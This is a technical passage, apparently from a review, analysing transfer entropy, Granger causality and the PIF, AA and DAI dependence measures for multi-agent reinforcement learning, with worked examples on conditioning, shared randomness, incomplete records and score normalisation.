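$$F_{X \to Y} = 2\, T_{X \to Y}$$

with both measures in natural units. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \sigma^2)$. Transfer entropy is a difference between two such entropies, so it equals half the logarithm of the ratio of the variances, and Granger causality is the whole logarithm. For example, if $X$'s past halves the error variance, Granger causality is 0.693 and transfer entropy is 0.347 nats, or half a bit.

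The equivalence lets researchers apply results about one measure to the other. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses it to show that a penalty from correlation between two processes lowers both their Granger causality and their transfer entropy.

The equivalence is of limited use for trained agents because most of the test environments have discrete actions, and even continuous movements, like those of the simulated robots in MaBrax, need not be Gaussian. Barnett and colleagues note that a positive Granger causality still implies a positive transfer entropy outside the Gaussian case. However, standard linear regression can miss a dependence that transfer entropy would detect. For instance, if one agent speeds up whenever its teammate moves far to the left or far to the right, a linear regression may find no relationship. One advantage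 of Granger causality is that its significance tests are straightforward, because statisticians know how its estimates behave in large samples when there is no real effect. In 2009, Barnett and colleagues knew of no comparable general result for transfer entropy.

Neither measure establishes causation in the ordinary sense. Barnett and colleagues write that only disturbing a system and observing the consequences can unambiguously identify its physical causes. Amblard and Michel add that any conclusion depends on which variables the researcher measured, and measuring another can overturn it.

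### Three or more agents

A third agent is the most obvious candidate for such a missing variable. Schreiber found, for example, that a sleeping patient's heart rate transferred more information to the breathing rate than the reverse, but acknowledged that both might be responding to something else. If we have a recording of the possible common cause $Z$, we can treat its past as known too. This gives conditional transfer entropy:

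$$T_{X \to Y \mid Z} = I(X_{t-l:t-1}; Y_t \mid Y_{t-k:t-1}, Z_{t-m:t-1})$$

where $m$ is the number of past steps of $Z$ that we include.

Suppose agent $Z$ acts at random and agent $X$ copies its previous action with 10% errors. Agent $Y$ might copy $Z$ with a delay of two steps, in which case $Z$ drives both of the others. Or it might copy $X$ with a delay of one step, in which case $X$ passes on what $Z$ did. $Y$ also makes 10% errors either way. With two steps of history for each agent, the values in bits are:

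| | $T_{X \to Y}$ | $T_{X \to Y \mid Z}$ | $T_{Z \to Y}$ | $T_{Z \to Y \mid X}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ copies $Z$ | 0.320 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.211 |
| $Y$ copies $X$ | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.320 | 0 |

In the top row, $X$'s last action and $Y$'s next action are both imperfect copies of what $Z$ did two steps before. They disagree 18% of the time, which leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty about $Y$ and gives a transfer entropy of 0.320 bits, although $X$ has no effect on $Y$. Once we know $Z$'s past, $X$ provides no further information about $Y$. In the bottom row, $Z$ has no direct link to $Y$, and conditioning on $X$ removes the apparent one.

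Ordinary transfer entropy is positive for both links in both systems, so we can't use it to tell which one is real. This problem grows with the number of agents. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) analysed networks in which influence branches out like a tree, and found that transfer entropy without suitable conditioning produced many false links. *Information Flows?* (2015) likewise describes separating direct from indirect dependence as the main improvement from conditioning.

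The conditional values are harder to interpret as amounts. When $Y$ copies $X$, it does so correctly 90% of the time, yet the conditional transfer entropy is only 0.211 bits, because $Z$'s past already predicts much of what $Y$ will do. If $X$ copied $Z$ without errors, the conditional value would be zero, and it would be impossible to tell from the recordings whether $Y$ was copying $X$ or $Z$.

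How we divide the credit also depends on the order in which we consider the sources. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) calls transfer entropy "apparent" when it is unconditional and "complete" when it conditions on every other causal source. With two sources, the total is the apparent transfer from one plus the conditional transfer from the other. When $Y$ copies $X$, the total is 0.531 bits. If we start with $X$, all 0.531 bits are credited to $X$ and none to $Z$. If we start with $Z$, 0.320 bits are credited to $Z$ and 0.211 to $X$.

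Conditioning on a third agent works only if we include enough of its history. In the system where $Z$ drives both of the others, including only $Z$'s last action would leave the false 0.320 bits unchanged. Each extra agent or time step multiplies the number of possible histories, and therefore the data we need. Conditioning on more agents can also raise the figure instead of lowering it, as in the changing lamp example, a point that James and colleagues stress.

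### Simulated robot soccer

Cliff, Lizier and colleagues applied conditional transfer entropy to the RoboCup 2D Simulation League, in which programs control two teams of soccer players (*Quantifying Long-Range Interactions and Coherent Structure in Multi-Agent Dynamics*, 2017). They matched Gliders, the runner-up in 2014, against Cyrus and HELIOS, two other teams from that year's top five. Developers had designed formations and tactics for the players, whose policies were not learned end to end. The study therefore demonstrates the method on a complicated team game but offers no evidence about what agents come to depend on when they learn together.

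The data were each player's changes of position from step to step. For every pair of opponents, Cliff and colleagues estimated how much one player's movement improved the prediction of the other's, given the other's own last movement and the ball's relative position. Conditioning on the ball makes sense because all the players react to it. They drew an arrow to each player from the opponent that most often transferred the most information to it over 400 games, and made a second diagram of each player's strongest outgoing link. They left out links between teammates.

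Every Cyrus player responded strongly to one Gliders defender, the right centre-back, which the researchers took as a sign that Cyrus preferred to attack down its left wing. Against HELIOS, the main link ran from all the HELIOS players to the left centre-back. Transfer was also weaker in the HELIOS games. The strongest link in the diagrams was about 0.4 bits, below the weakest in the Cyrus games. The Gliders developers used the Cyrus finding to strengthen their defence against attacks down Cyrus's left wing, and over more than 6,000 games their average winning margin rose from 1.55 to 1.80 goals.

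This improvement is good evidence that Cyrus favoured one wing, though a simple plot of the ball's path also showed this. The arrows are less reliable. The method gives every player an incoming arrow even if no opponent affects it, and Cliff and colleagues skipped significance tests on the links to save computation. They also set $k = 1$, which accounts for only the player's last movement. A soccer player's run lasts many steps, so this may leave out much of the player's relevant past, and some of the measured transfer could be false. Cliff and colleagues describe the links as observational correlations rather than strict causation.

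They did run significance tests on the relationship between information measures and results. "Responsiveness" was the average transfer that players received from their opponents, and "rigidity" was how well a player's own last movement predicted the next one. For each game, Cliff and colleagues took the difference between Gliders and its opponent on these measures and correlated it with the goal difference:

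| Gliders minus opponent | Against Cyrus | Against HELIOS |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness, whole team | −0.601 | −0.466 |
| Responsiveness of defenders to attackers | 0.607 | 0.455 |
| Responsiveness of midfielders to midfielders | 0.338 | 0.616 |
| Responsiveness of attackers to defenders | −0.427 | 0.211 |
| Rigidity, whole team | −0.613 | −0.683 |

All 16 correlations they calculated, including these ten, were significant at the 0.01 level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows. Gliders tended to do better when its defenders responded more to the attackers they faced, but worse when the team as a whole was more responsive. Cliff and colleagues point out that high responsiveness can mean good marking or a helpless chase, so you can't tell from the number alone whether the reactions were useful.

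The correlations for attackers have opposite signs against the two opponents. The researchers attribute this to attackers spending more time in midfield against HELIOS, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. They also think the score is unlikely to affect the information measures directly, and suggest a common cause instead. They seem to dismiss a direct effect a little too quickly, since every goal sends both teams back for a kick-off and so changes how the players move.

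## Does one agent's behaviour depend on another's observations, actions or past?

Cliff and colleagues' soccer study used only the positions of the players and the ball. Researchers who train their own agents can also record what each agent observed and, for a recurrent policy, its hidden state. In 2026, Tessera and colleagues used such records to define three measures of dependence between two agents, $i$ and $j$:

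$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = I(O_t^i, \tau_{t-1}^i;\; A_t^j \mid O_t^j, \tau_{t-1}^j)$$

$$\text{AA} = I(A_t^i;\; A_t^j \mid O_t^i, O_t^j)$$

$$\text{DAI}_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau_{t-1}^i;\; A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the episode.

Private information flow (PIF) measures how much information agent $i$'s history and current observation add about agent $j$'s action when $j$'s own history and observation are already known. HAR can show that an agent uses its memory, but not whether it is remembering its surroundings or its teammates. Tessera and colleagues introduced PIF to separate these cases, and they take a positive value as a sign that information held by one agent matters to another agent's decisions.

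Action–action coupling (AA) is the dependence between two agents' simultaneous actions, given both current observations. Tessera and colleagues regard a positive AA as consistent with a convention or with symmetry breaking, where similar agents take on different roles, such as heading for different landmarks. According to the documentation for their PyPI package, *dec pomdp diagnostics*, an unobserved common cause could also produce a positive AA.

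Directed action information (DAI) measures how much information agent $i$'s past adds about agent $j$'s current action, given $j$'s own past. Tessera and colleagues intend it to detect agents that respond to their partners over time. One of their decision rules treats a DAI above its baseline as evidence of "genuine causal influence", but they write elsewhere that their measures show statistical dependence, not causation.

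DAI differs from Massey's directed information by omitting the simultaneous term, averaging over the episode and using observations. If we applied Massey's definition to the two agents' actions, we would take only $j$'s past actions as known. DAI takes $j$'s past observations as known too, and it includes $i$'s past observations in the source. Adding $j$'s observations greatly changes what the measure can detect.

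### Why PIF should be zero

Under decentralised execution, we can write agent $j$'s action as

$$A_t^j = g(\tau_{t-1}^j, O_t^j, \varepsilon_t^j)$$

where $g$ represents $j$'s policy and $\varepsilon_t^j$ is fresh random noise, independent of everything that has happened so far. Once we know $j$'s history and observation, only the noise can still vary, and nothing in agent $i$'s record helps predict the noise. Therefore

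$$p(a^j \mid \tau^i, o^i, \tau^j, o^j) = \pi^j(a^j \mid \tau^j, o^j)$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain agent $i$'s history or observation, so PIF is exactly zero. The same argument gives a memoryless policy an HAR of zero.

This result follows from the definitions and holds in any task, however closely the agents cooperate. It holds even if they send each other messages, because the messages arrive as observations. Agent $j$ can act on agent $i$'s private information only if that information has reached $j$, in which case it is already in $j$'s record and $i$'s record adds nothing.

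Tessera and colleagues approximate the full history as they do for HAR, but add past actions to the window for feed-forward policies. PIF should still be zero, because the record contains everything the agent used.

Teams trained with IPPO or MAPPO use decentralised execution. Tessera and colleagues nevertheless report a PIF above its baseline in 26 of 37 tasks, so the excess must come from the estimation method or from a departure from these assumptions.

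### AA and shared memories

AA is also zero if the agents have feed-forward policies. Each agent's action then depends only on its own current observation and its own noise, so the two actions are independent given both observations.

In *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) wanted to train agents with an extra reward for mutual information between their simultaneous actions, as when wolves close in on prey from several sides at once. They noted that if separate policies all see the full state, this information is always zero and the extra reward has no effect. *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming* (2022) assumes the same independence between actions in its model, on the grounds that agents choose their actions locally.

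Recurrent policies can have a positive AA because the agents' memories may be related. Suppose two agents see a lamp at step 1, which is on or off with equal probability. At step 2 they can no longer see it, and each presses a button if it remembers the lamp was on, with a 10% error rate. Their actions match 82% of the time, so AA is 0.320 bits, although neither agent affects the other. If the lamp stayed visible at step 2, AA would be zero, even if the agents pressed their buttons in exactly the same episodes.

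The agents' memories also set an upper limit on AA. Given both observations, agent $i$'s action can help predict agent $j$'s action only by revealing something about what $j$ remembers. It can't be more informative than $j$'s memory itself:

$$\text{AA} \le I(\tau_{t-1}^j; A_t^j \mid O_t^i, O_t^j) \le I(\tau_{t-1}^j; A_t^j \mid O_t^j) = \text{HAR}_j$$

The second inequality holds because knowing $O_t^i$ can reduce our uncertainty about $j$'s action, but makes no difference once we know $j$'s history. By symmetry, AA can't exceed agent $i$'s HAR either. In the lamp example, AA is 0.320 bits and each agent's HAR is 0.531 bits. If either agent has no memory, AA is zero.

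This makes AA a poor test for conventions. Suppose one agent always heads for the left landmark and its teammate for the right one. Given what both agents observe, knowing one agent's action doesn't help predict the other's, so AA is zero. AA is positive only if the roles vary between episodes, the agents remember them, and their current observations don't fully reveal them. The blind feed-forward agents in Tessera and colleagues' Prediction Game relied on conventions alone, but their AA would be exactly zero.

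Such conventions can appear in AA when a researcher pools recordings from different teams. Suppose two memoryless agents in one team always pass each other on the left, while those in another team always pass on the right. AA is zero within each team but 1 bit in an equal mixture of recordings from both, because one agent's action shows which team it belongs to.

### DAI and the arrival of news

Neither result rules out influence that is delayed by a step. Kim and colleagues contrast their simultaneous measure with earlier work on "social influence", one version of which relates an agent's action to a teammate's action at the next step. By then, the teammate may have observed the effects of the first action. DAI can detect this delayed influence, but only when the information reaches the teammate.

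To see why, we can apply the chain rule to agent $j$'s new observation and action together:

$$I(\tau_{t-1}^i; O_t^j, A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j) = I(\tau_{t-1}^i; O_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j) + I(\tau_{t-1}^i; A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j, O_t^j)$$

The last term is zero for the same reason as PIF. The left-hand side is at least as large as the information about the action alone, so each term in the DAI sum satisfies

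$$I(\tau_{t-1}^i; A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j) \le I(\tau_{t-1}^i; O_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j)$$

The right-hand side measures how much agent $i$'s past helps predict $j$'s new observation, given everything $j$ had seen and done before. DAI counts only new information that reaches $j$ at step $t$, and only as far as $j$'s action at that step reflects it.

The following table shows the consequence for the sender and receiver at step 2, the only step at which the receiver acts. The last column gives the directed information between the agents' actions alone, counting the message as the sender's action.

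| | OAR | HAR | PIF | AA | DAI | Directed information between actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Version B | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |

(Averaging over the two steps of version A would halve its DAI to 0.266 bits.)

In version A, the message arrives at step 2, so the sender's past contains information that the receiver's past doesn't. In version B, the message arrived at step 1 and is already in the receiver's history, so the sender's past adds nothing. Yet the receiver relies on the sender equally in both versions, because without the message the receiver would have to guess and its success rate would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. In version B, HAR shows that the receiver uses its memory, but none of Tessera and colleagues' measures connects that memory to the sender.

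Directed information between actions does detect the link in version B, because the receiver's past actions don't reveal the message. But it also finds false links because it ignores observations. Suppose both agents see the lamp at step 1, and one presses its button immediately while the other waits until step 2. The first agent's action predicts the second's, so there is 1 bit of directed information between their actions. DAI correctly gives zero, because the second agent's history already includes the lamp. Conditioning on $j$'s observations removes any information $j$ has already seen, whether it came from agent $i$ or from somewhere else.

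The other agent's information need not come from agent $i$ either. If agent $i$ sees the lamp at step 1, and the other agent sees it at step 2 and acts on it, DAI is positive at step 2 even if agent $i$ did nothing.

Tessera and colleagues chose directed information rather than a fixed time lag so that DAI would capture dependence whatever the delay. This works when the delay is in the environment. For example, if a message takes three steps to arrive and the receiver acts on it on arrival, DAI captures the dependence because the sender's full history still contains the message. But DAI misses the dependence if the delay is in the receiver's memory, as in version B.

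The result is similar when the same information remains useful during an episode. Suppose a speaker tells a listener which of four equally likely landmarks to visit, and each landmark requires a different direction of travel. The listener hears the message at step 2 and moves towards the landmark for the rest of a 20-step episode. Its move at step 2 contributes 2 bits, and its later moves contribute nothing. DAI is therefore 2/20, or 0.1 bits, although the listener needs the message for every move. If the speaker announced a new random landmark at every step, and the listener always followed the latest message, DAI would be 1.9 bits.

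Even if the speaker repeats the original message at every step, DAI is still zero from step 3 onwards, because the next message can be predicted from the listener's history. A feed-forward listener has no memory, though, so it needs to hear the message at every step to act correctly.

Unlike HAR, DAI depends on when the researcher records the hidden state, which must be before the network processes the current observation. Otherwise, the state would already contain the new information in that observation, and DAI would be zero in every task.

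### Shared random numbers

The argument that PIF must be zero assumes that each agent has its own random noise. Agents can instead receive random numbers from a common source, which lets them coordinate without sharing what they see. *Policy Iteration for DEC-POMDPs* introduced this idea to Dec-POMDPs as a "correlation device". As *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) explains, the device runs independently of the environment, and every agent can observe the device's state at each step. The device can improve the team's performance when the agents have limited memory.

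If the agents have enough memory and each has a separate policy, shared randomness can't raise the highest expected return the team can achieve in a fixed-length task. The team's expected return is an average over the possible sequences of random numbers. At least one sequence must give a return at least as high as that average, and the agents could memorise that sequence and use it in every episode.

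The argument fails when all agents must use the same policy and can't tell themselves apart. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) studies this situation in the XOR game, where two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if their choices differ. Identical agents that see the same thing have the same action probabilities, so they succeed at most half the time. With separate policies, they could succeed every time if one always chose 0 and the other always chose 1.

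In Patil and colleagues' method, every agent draws a random number at each step and shares it with the team. An agent then ignores information about teammates with lower numbers, which gives otherwise identical agents different inputs. The method achieved a success rate of 1.0 in the two-agent game. Standard methods, including IPPO and MAPPO, achieved 0.5 when the agents sampled their actions and 0 when they always took the most probable one. With three agents and three actions, Patil and colleagues' method again achieved 1.0, while the standard methods achieved 0.22, the same as random choice. One other method also scored 1.0, but its agents choose in a fixed order and can take earlier choices into account, so they don't act independently within a step.

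For the two-agent game with shared random numbers, PIF and AA depend entirely on what the researcher records:

| Random numbers appear in | PIF from $i$ to $j$ | AA |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents' records | 0 | 0 |
| Agent $i$'s record only | 1 bit | 0 |
| Neither record | 0 | 1 bit |

The agents behave the same way in all three cases. When both records include the numbers, the numbers fully explain the actions. When neither does, one agent's action is the only clue to the other's, and PIF doesn't use agent $i$'s current action.

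PIF can be positive even if the numbers are missing from both records, as long as the same number affects more than one step. Suppose the agents share a hidden random bit that stays the same for the whole episode. Agent $i$ acts on it at step 1 and agent $j$ acts on it at step 2. At step 2, $i$'s past action reveals the bit but $j$'s record doesn't, so PIF is 1 bit. DAI is also 1 bit.

Kim and colleagues fed a common random variable into all the policies during training, so that simultaneous actions could carry information about each other even when the state was known. *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already proposed the same approach, and notes that the actions are dependent only because the random variable is unobserved.

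### Incomplete records

A researcher might also fail to record inputs other than shared random numbers. For example, if the receiver in version A gets its message through a separate channel that isn't part of the recorded observation, PIF is 0.531 bits.

*Value Functions Factorization with Latent State Information Sharing* (2022) uses a similar quantity deliberately. In this training method, agents share encoded information, and the method tries to increase

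$$I(A_j; M_i \mid T_j, M_j)$$

where $M_i$ is agent $i$'s encoded message, $T_j$ is agent $j$'s history, and $M_j$ is $j$'s own message. This can be positive because $i$'s message can affect $j$'s action but isn't among the variables we take as known. If we added the message to $j$'s record, as we do in PIF when messages arrive as observations, the value would be zero.

A shortened history can have the same effect for recurrent agents. Suppose the receiver gets the bit at step 1 and acts on it at step 5, while the sender can see the bit at every step. If the researcher records only the last three steps of history and the current observation, the bit is missing from the receiver's record but not from the sender's. PIF is then 0.531 bits, though it would be zero if the record included the receiver's hidden state.

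This could easily happen by accident. According to PyPI, if a user supplies no hidden states for a recurrent policy, the software gives a warning and uses a window of recent steps instead. Compressing the hidden state into fewer numbers, or rounding it, can also discard information the agent used. In all these cases, a positive PIF can mean that agent $j$ acted on something that agent $i$ also knew, so it doesn't show that the information was private to $i$.

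A feed-forward policy uses only the current observation. If the record of that observation is complete, PIF is zero for any window length, so a short window does no harm.

### What is a teammate's knowledge worth?

PIF depends on the action $j$ actually took, so it can't measure how useful one agent's private knowledge would be to another. Suppose the sender can see the bit but can't send it. The receiver can only guess, with a success rate of 0.5. Sharing the sender's observation would raise this to 1.0, yet PIF is zero. PIF is also zero in versions A and B, where the receiver already gets the bit and sharing the sender's observation would not help.

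An alternative is to consider the action agent $j$ should take rather than the one it takes. *Fully Decentralized Policies for Multi-Agent Systems* (2017) does this to decide what information to send to an agent that is learning to reproduce a target action. In one example, the agent sees the first of ten related variables and can receive one more. The best choice is the ninth, which is closely related to the target action but only weakly related to the variable the agent already sees. For the receiver that gets no message, the target action is the bit itself, so the sender's observation would add 1 bit of information about that action.

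This method requires a known target action. Even then, information about that action may be worth very little, as in Polani and colleagues' quiz show when the two prizes were nearly equal.

We can avoid both problems by measuring the gain in return when agents share their observations. *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information* (Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar gain for a single agent, as the increase in its expected return when it sees some hidden features of the environment for $K$ steps. The agent can either find a new policy that uses the extra information or keep its existing policy and only update its beliefs. The gain with a new policy is always at least as large as the gain with the existing one.

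How long an agent can observe something can matter, as well as what it observes. In one example, a self-driving car has to choose between two routes at a junction. Seeing the hidden traffic for one step lets the car set off sooner, but it still takes the less efficient route. If it is guaranteed to see the traffic for several steps, it sometimes takes the more efficient one.

To apply this to a team, we could add agent $i$'s observations to agent $j$'s input, retrain the team, and compare its return with that of a team retrained without them. We can rarely keep the existing policy, because an ordinary neural network can't accept new inputs without retraining. With several teammates, the gain from sharing one agent's observations may depend on which others already share theirs. Mahmud and colleagues handle the equivalent problem for features with the Shapley value, which averages each feature's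 gain over every possible order of revealing the features.

Extra information can never reduce the expected return of optimal policies, because an agent can always ignore it. Trained policies can still do worse with it, because more inputs can make learning harder and the team may settle on a worse convention by chance. A fair comparison therefore requires many training runs.

The Prediction Game is a rough example. Seeing what their neighbours did raised average return by 1.03 points for recurrent teams and 0.36 for feed-forward teams, out of about 10.

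## What does a normalised score mean?

Raw values in bits are hard to compare across tasks, because an observation can carry more information about an action when there are more possible actions. The receiver has two possible actions, so its OAR can't exceed 1 bit. For an agent with ten possible actions, as in SMAX, the maximum is 3.32 bits. An OAR of 0.9 bits would be close to the maximum for the receiver but only about a quarter of the maximum in SMAX.

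Tessera and colleagues therefore divided each of their 2026 measures by an entropy:

| Measure | Divisor |
|---|---|
| OAR | $\mathbb{H}(A_t^i)$ |
| HAR | $\mathbb{H}(A_t^i \mid O_t^i)$ |
| PIF from $i$ to $j$ | $\mathbb{H}(A_t^j \mid O_t^j, \tau_{t-1}^j)$ |
| AA | $\mathbb{H}(A_t^j \mid O_t^i, O_t^j)$ |
| DAI from $i$ to $j$ | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{H}(A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j)$ |

Each divisor is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows only what the measure takes as known. If we write $Z$ for that knowledge and $X$ for the source of new information, the ratio is

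$$\frac{I(X;A \mid Z)}{\mathbb{H}(A \mid Z)} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{H}(A \mid X, Z)}{\mathbb{H}(A \mid Z)}$$

For DAI, we average the numerator and denominator over the episode before dividing. The ratio is the share of the remaining uncertainty that $X$ removes. For discrete actions, it lies between 0 and 1 whenever the denominator isn't zero.

For the receiver in version A, normalised OAR is 0.531/1, or 0.531. Knowing the observation leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the action. The receiver's memory removes none of it, so normalised HAR is 0/0.469, or 0.

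AA is the same in both directions, but its ratio may differ between them. Suppose the actions of agents $i$ and $j$ share 1 bit given both observations, and $i$'s action has an entropy of 1 bit while $j$'s has 2 bits. The shared bit is all of the uncertainty about $i$'s action but half of the uncertainty about $j$'s.

### Shares of different totals

OAR and HAR sum to the information that observation and history jointly carry, but the sum of their normalised versions has no useful meaning. The recurrent learner in the simplified Prediction Game had an OAR of 1.08 bits and an HAR of 0.92 bits. Its normalised OAR was 0.54, and its normalised HAR was 1 because memory removes all the uncertainty that the observation leaves.

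We can express HAR as a share of the total action entropy instead:

$$\frac{\text{HAR}}{\mathbb{H}(A)} = \text{HAR}^{\text{norm}} \times (1 - \text{OAR}^{\text{norm}})$$

This can make a large difference. Tessera and colleagues report a normalised HAR of 0.09 for recurrent IPPO teams both in a five-unit SMAX scenario and in an Overcooked kitchen called Coordination Ring. Normalised OAR was 0.33 in the first and 0.74 in the second. Memory therefore accounted for about 6% of the action entropy in SMAX and 2% in Overcooked. (These figures are rough, because they come from averages over ten training runs.)

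Researchers had already normalised transfer entropy in much the same way, by dividing it by $\mathbb{H}(Y_t \mid Y_{t-k:t-1})$. Some divide by the full entropy $\mathbb{H}(Y_t)$ instead, and others first subtract the average transfer entropy of shuffled recordings.

In the earlier example, $X$ copied $Y$ perfectly, but transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ fell from 1 bit to 0.469 bits as $k$ rose from 1 to 2. Normalising solves this problem, because the ratio is 1 in both cases. However, it doesn't remove false transfer. With $k = 1$, the ratio from $X$ to $Y$ is 0.531, although $X$ has no effect on $Y$.

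### High ratios from rare decisions

Suppose an agent presses a button at every step unless it remembers a warning light, which happens in 1% of cases. The light is no longer visible when the agent acts. If the agent never makes a mistake, its HAR is only 0.081 bits, the entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. Its memory removes all of that uncertainty, so its normalised HAR is 1. The receiver in version B needs its memory for every decision, yet its normalised HAR is only 0.531 because it sometimes makes mistakes.

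If a policy is deterministic, the observation and history together determine the action, so normalised HAR is 1 whenever the observation alone leaves any uncertainty about the action. It is 1 whether memory affects half of the agent's actions or one in a thousand. For the same reason, normalised OAR is 1 for any deterministic feed-forward policy whose action ever varies. Papers should report the value in bits alongside the ratio, though neither measures how much the decisions matter, since a response to a rare warning could save the whole team.

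If the divisor is zero, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that always does the same thing therefore has no normalised OAR or HAR. An agent that acts perfectly on a lamp it can see has a normalised OAR of 1 but no normalised HAR. Normalised PIF is undefined for every deterministic policy with a complete record, because its divisor consists entirely of agent $j$'s random noise.

A very small divisor also magnifies errors. If an estimate of PIF is 0.01 bits too high, the ratio is 0.02 too high for a receiver with a 10% error rate, but 0.12 too high for one with a 1% error rate. By default, the software that Tessera and colleagues released reports a dependence when a ratio exceeds its baseline by at least 0.01. For the receiver with the 1% error rate, a difference of less than a thousandth of a bit would be enough.

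### Random choice lowers the score

The ratios also depend on how randomly an agent chooses its actions. This is the receiver's normalised OAR in version A at different error rates:

| Error rate | Normalised OAR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.919 |
| 10% | 0.531 |
| 25% | 0.189 |
| 49% | 0.0003 |

In every row, the receiver responds to the same bit, and its most probable action is the correct one. If it always took that action instead of sampling from its probabilities, normalised OAR would be 1 in every row.

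Training settings affect this randomness too. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, which encourages agents to vary their actions so that they explore. In *High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained IPPO teams with different weights on this bonus in Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai. Larger weights lowered the return, but always taking the most probable action after training often made up for the loss. The policies had evidently learned useful responses that random sampling partly hid.

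Tessera and colleagues gave the bonus a default weight of 0.04 in the original Overcooked, 0.01 in MPE, Hanabi and Overcooked V2, 0.000002 in MaBrax, and 0 in SMAX. Differences in the ratios between these environments may therefore partly reflect the training settings. We can't correct for this using the weights alone, because the bonus's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between environments. The original Overcooked had the largest weight, yet its normalised OAR was between 0.65 and 0.77, higher than in many of the other tasks.

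A larger bonus can also change what the agents learn to do. Forkel and colleagues proved that if a policy stores separate action preferences for every possible history, a large enough bonus makes training converge to the same joint policy from any starting point. To isolate the effect of random choice, we should therefore compare two sets of recordings of the same trained team, one with sampled actions and one with the most probable actions. The team may still encounter different situations in the two sets.

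Random choice can have an especially large effect on DAI. Consider again the listener that hears only once, at step 2 of 20, which of four landmarks to visit. Suppose it stands still at step 1 and makes no mistakes. Only its move at step 2 is uncertain given its past, so its DAI of 0.1 bits equals the divisor and the ratio is 1.

Now suppose 10% of its moves go in a wrong direction, chosen at random from the other three. Each move after step 2 then has 0.627 bits of uncertainty that the speaker's past can't remove, and the ratio falls to 0.10. If the speaker instead announced a new random landmark at every step, the same error rate would reduce the ratio only from 1 to 0.69.

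### Continuous actions

Dividing by entropy works less well when actions are continuous, as in MaBrax. The usual replacement for entropy is differential entropy, which uses a probability density $p(a)$:

$$h(A) = -\int p(a) \log_2 p(a)\, da$$

An action that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width $w$ has differential entropy $\log_2 w$. This is negative when $w$ is less than 1, and it changes with the unit of measurement. Mutual information stays the same, because a change of unit shifts $h(A)$ and $h(A \mid O)$ by equal amounts.

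Suppose an observation shows which quarter of its range an action will fall in, but nothing more. OAR is 2 bits in any unit, but the ratio can be almost anything:

| Width of the range | $h(A)$ | $h(A \mid O)$ | OAR | $\text{OAR}/h(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.32 | 3.32 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | undefined |
| 0.5 | −1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

All five rows describe the same behaviour. When the ratio is 1, the action can still fall anywhere within a quarter of its range, so the observation doesn't determine the action.

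In their documentation, Tessera and colleagues give every normalised measure a range of 0 to 1, but they don't explain how the software keeps scores for continuous actions within that range. Division alone can't guarantee this. The software may cap larger values at 1 or calculate the divisor in some other way.

The MaBrax results suggest that something like this is happening. Tessera and colleagues tested four training methods on each of five robots, and in four of these 20 cases, normalised OAR was 1.00 with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00. A cap would produce this lack of variation. If the value were a share, the observation would leave no uncertainty for memory to remove, and normalised HAR would be undefined. Yet it was 0.03 in one of the four cases, a recurrent IPPO team controlling a running robot called HalfCheetah.

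Other MaBrax values are missing because of what the paper calls "degenerate action entropy". With discrete actions, this would mean that the action never varied, but continuous actions can have zero or negative entropy even if they vary a lot. For HalfCheetah with feed-forward MAPPO, normalised OAR is undefined but normalised HAR is 0.53. This is odd because knowing the observation can't increase entropy, so if $h(A)$ is zero or negative, $h(A \mid O)$ must be too, and neither can serve as a divisor. The software probably estimates the two entropies differently, so I would not treat the MaBrax ratios as shares of uncertainty or compare them with ratios for discrete actions.

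One alternative is to sort continuous actions into bins, as Reid and colleagues did with their robot arm. Binned actions can't have negative entropy, but the ratio then depends on the number of bins. In the example above, the ratio would be 1 with four equal bins, 0.67 with eight and 0.38 with 40.

If the observation and action are jointly Gaussian, we can avoid the problem by converting OAR into the share of the action's variance that the observation explains:

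$$1 - 2^{-2\,\text{OAR}} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(A \mid O)}{\operatorname{Var}(A)}$$

This share doesn't depend on the unit. An OAR of 2 bits corresponds to 94% of the variance.

### Two very different scores for Hanabi

In 2025, Tessera and colleagues reported that the information between observation and action in Hanabi was 69% of its theoretical maximum. In 2026, Tessera and colleagues reported a normalised OAR of only 0.10 to 0.14, depending on the training method.

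The two papers use different divisors, but this can't explain the fall. The 2025 paper divides by the largest possible action entropy, and the 2026 paper divides by the entropy of the actions the agents took. The second divisor can't be larger than the first, so changing the divisor alone would leave the score at 0.69 or raise it. For example, if the agents' action entropy were 80% of the maximum, the score would rise to 0.86.

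The scores for the five-unit SMAX scenario rose, as expected, from 22% in 2025 to between 29% and 33% for IPPO in 2026. In Hanabi, the estimated mutual information itself must have fallen to about a fifth of its earlier value or less.

Several other things could have affected the result:
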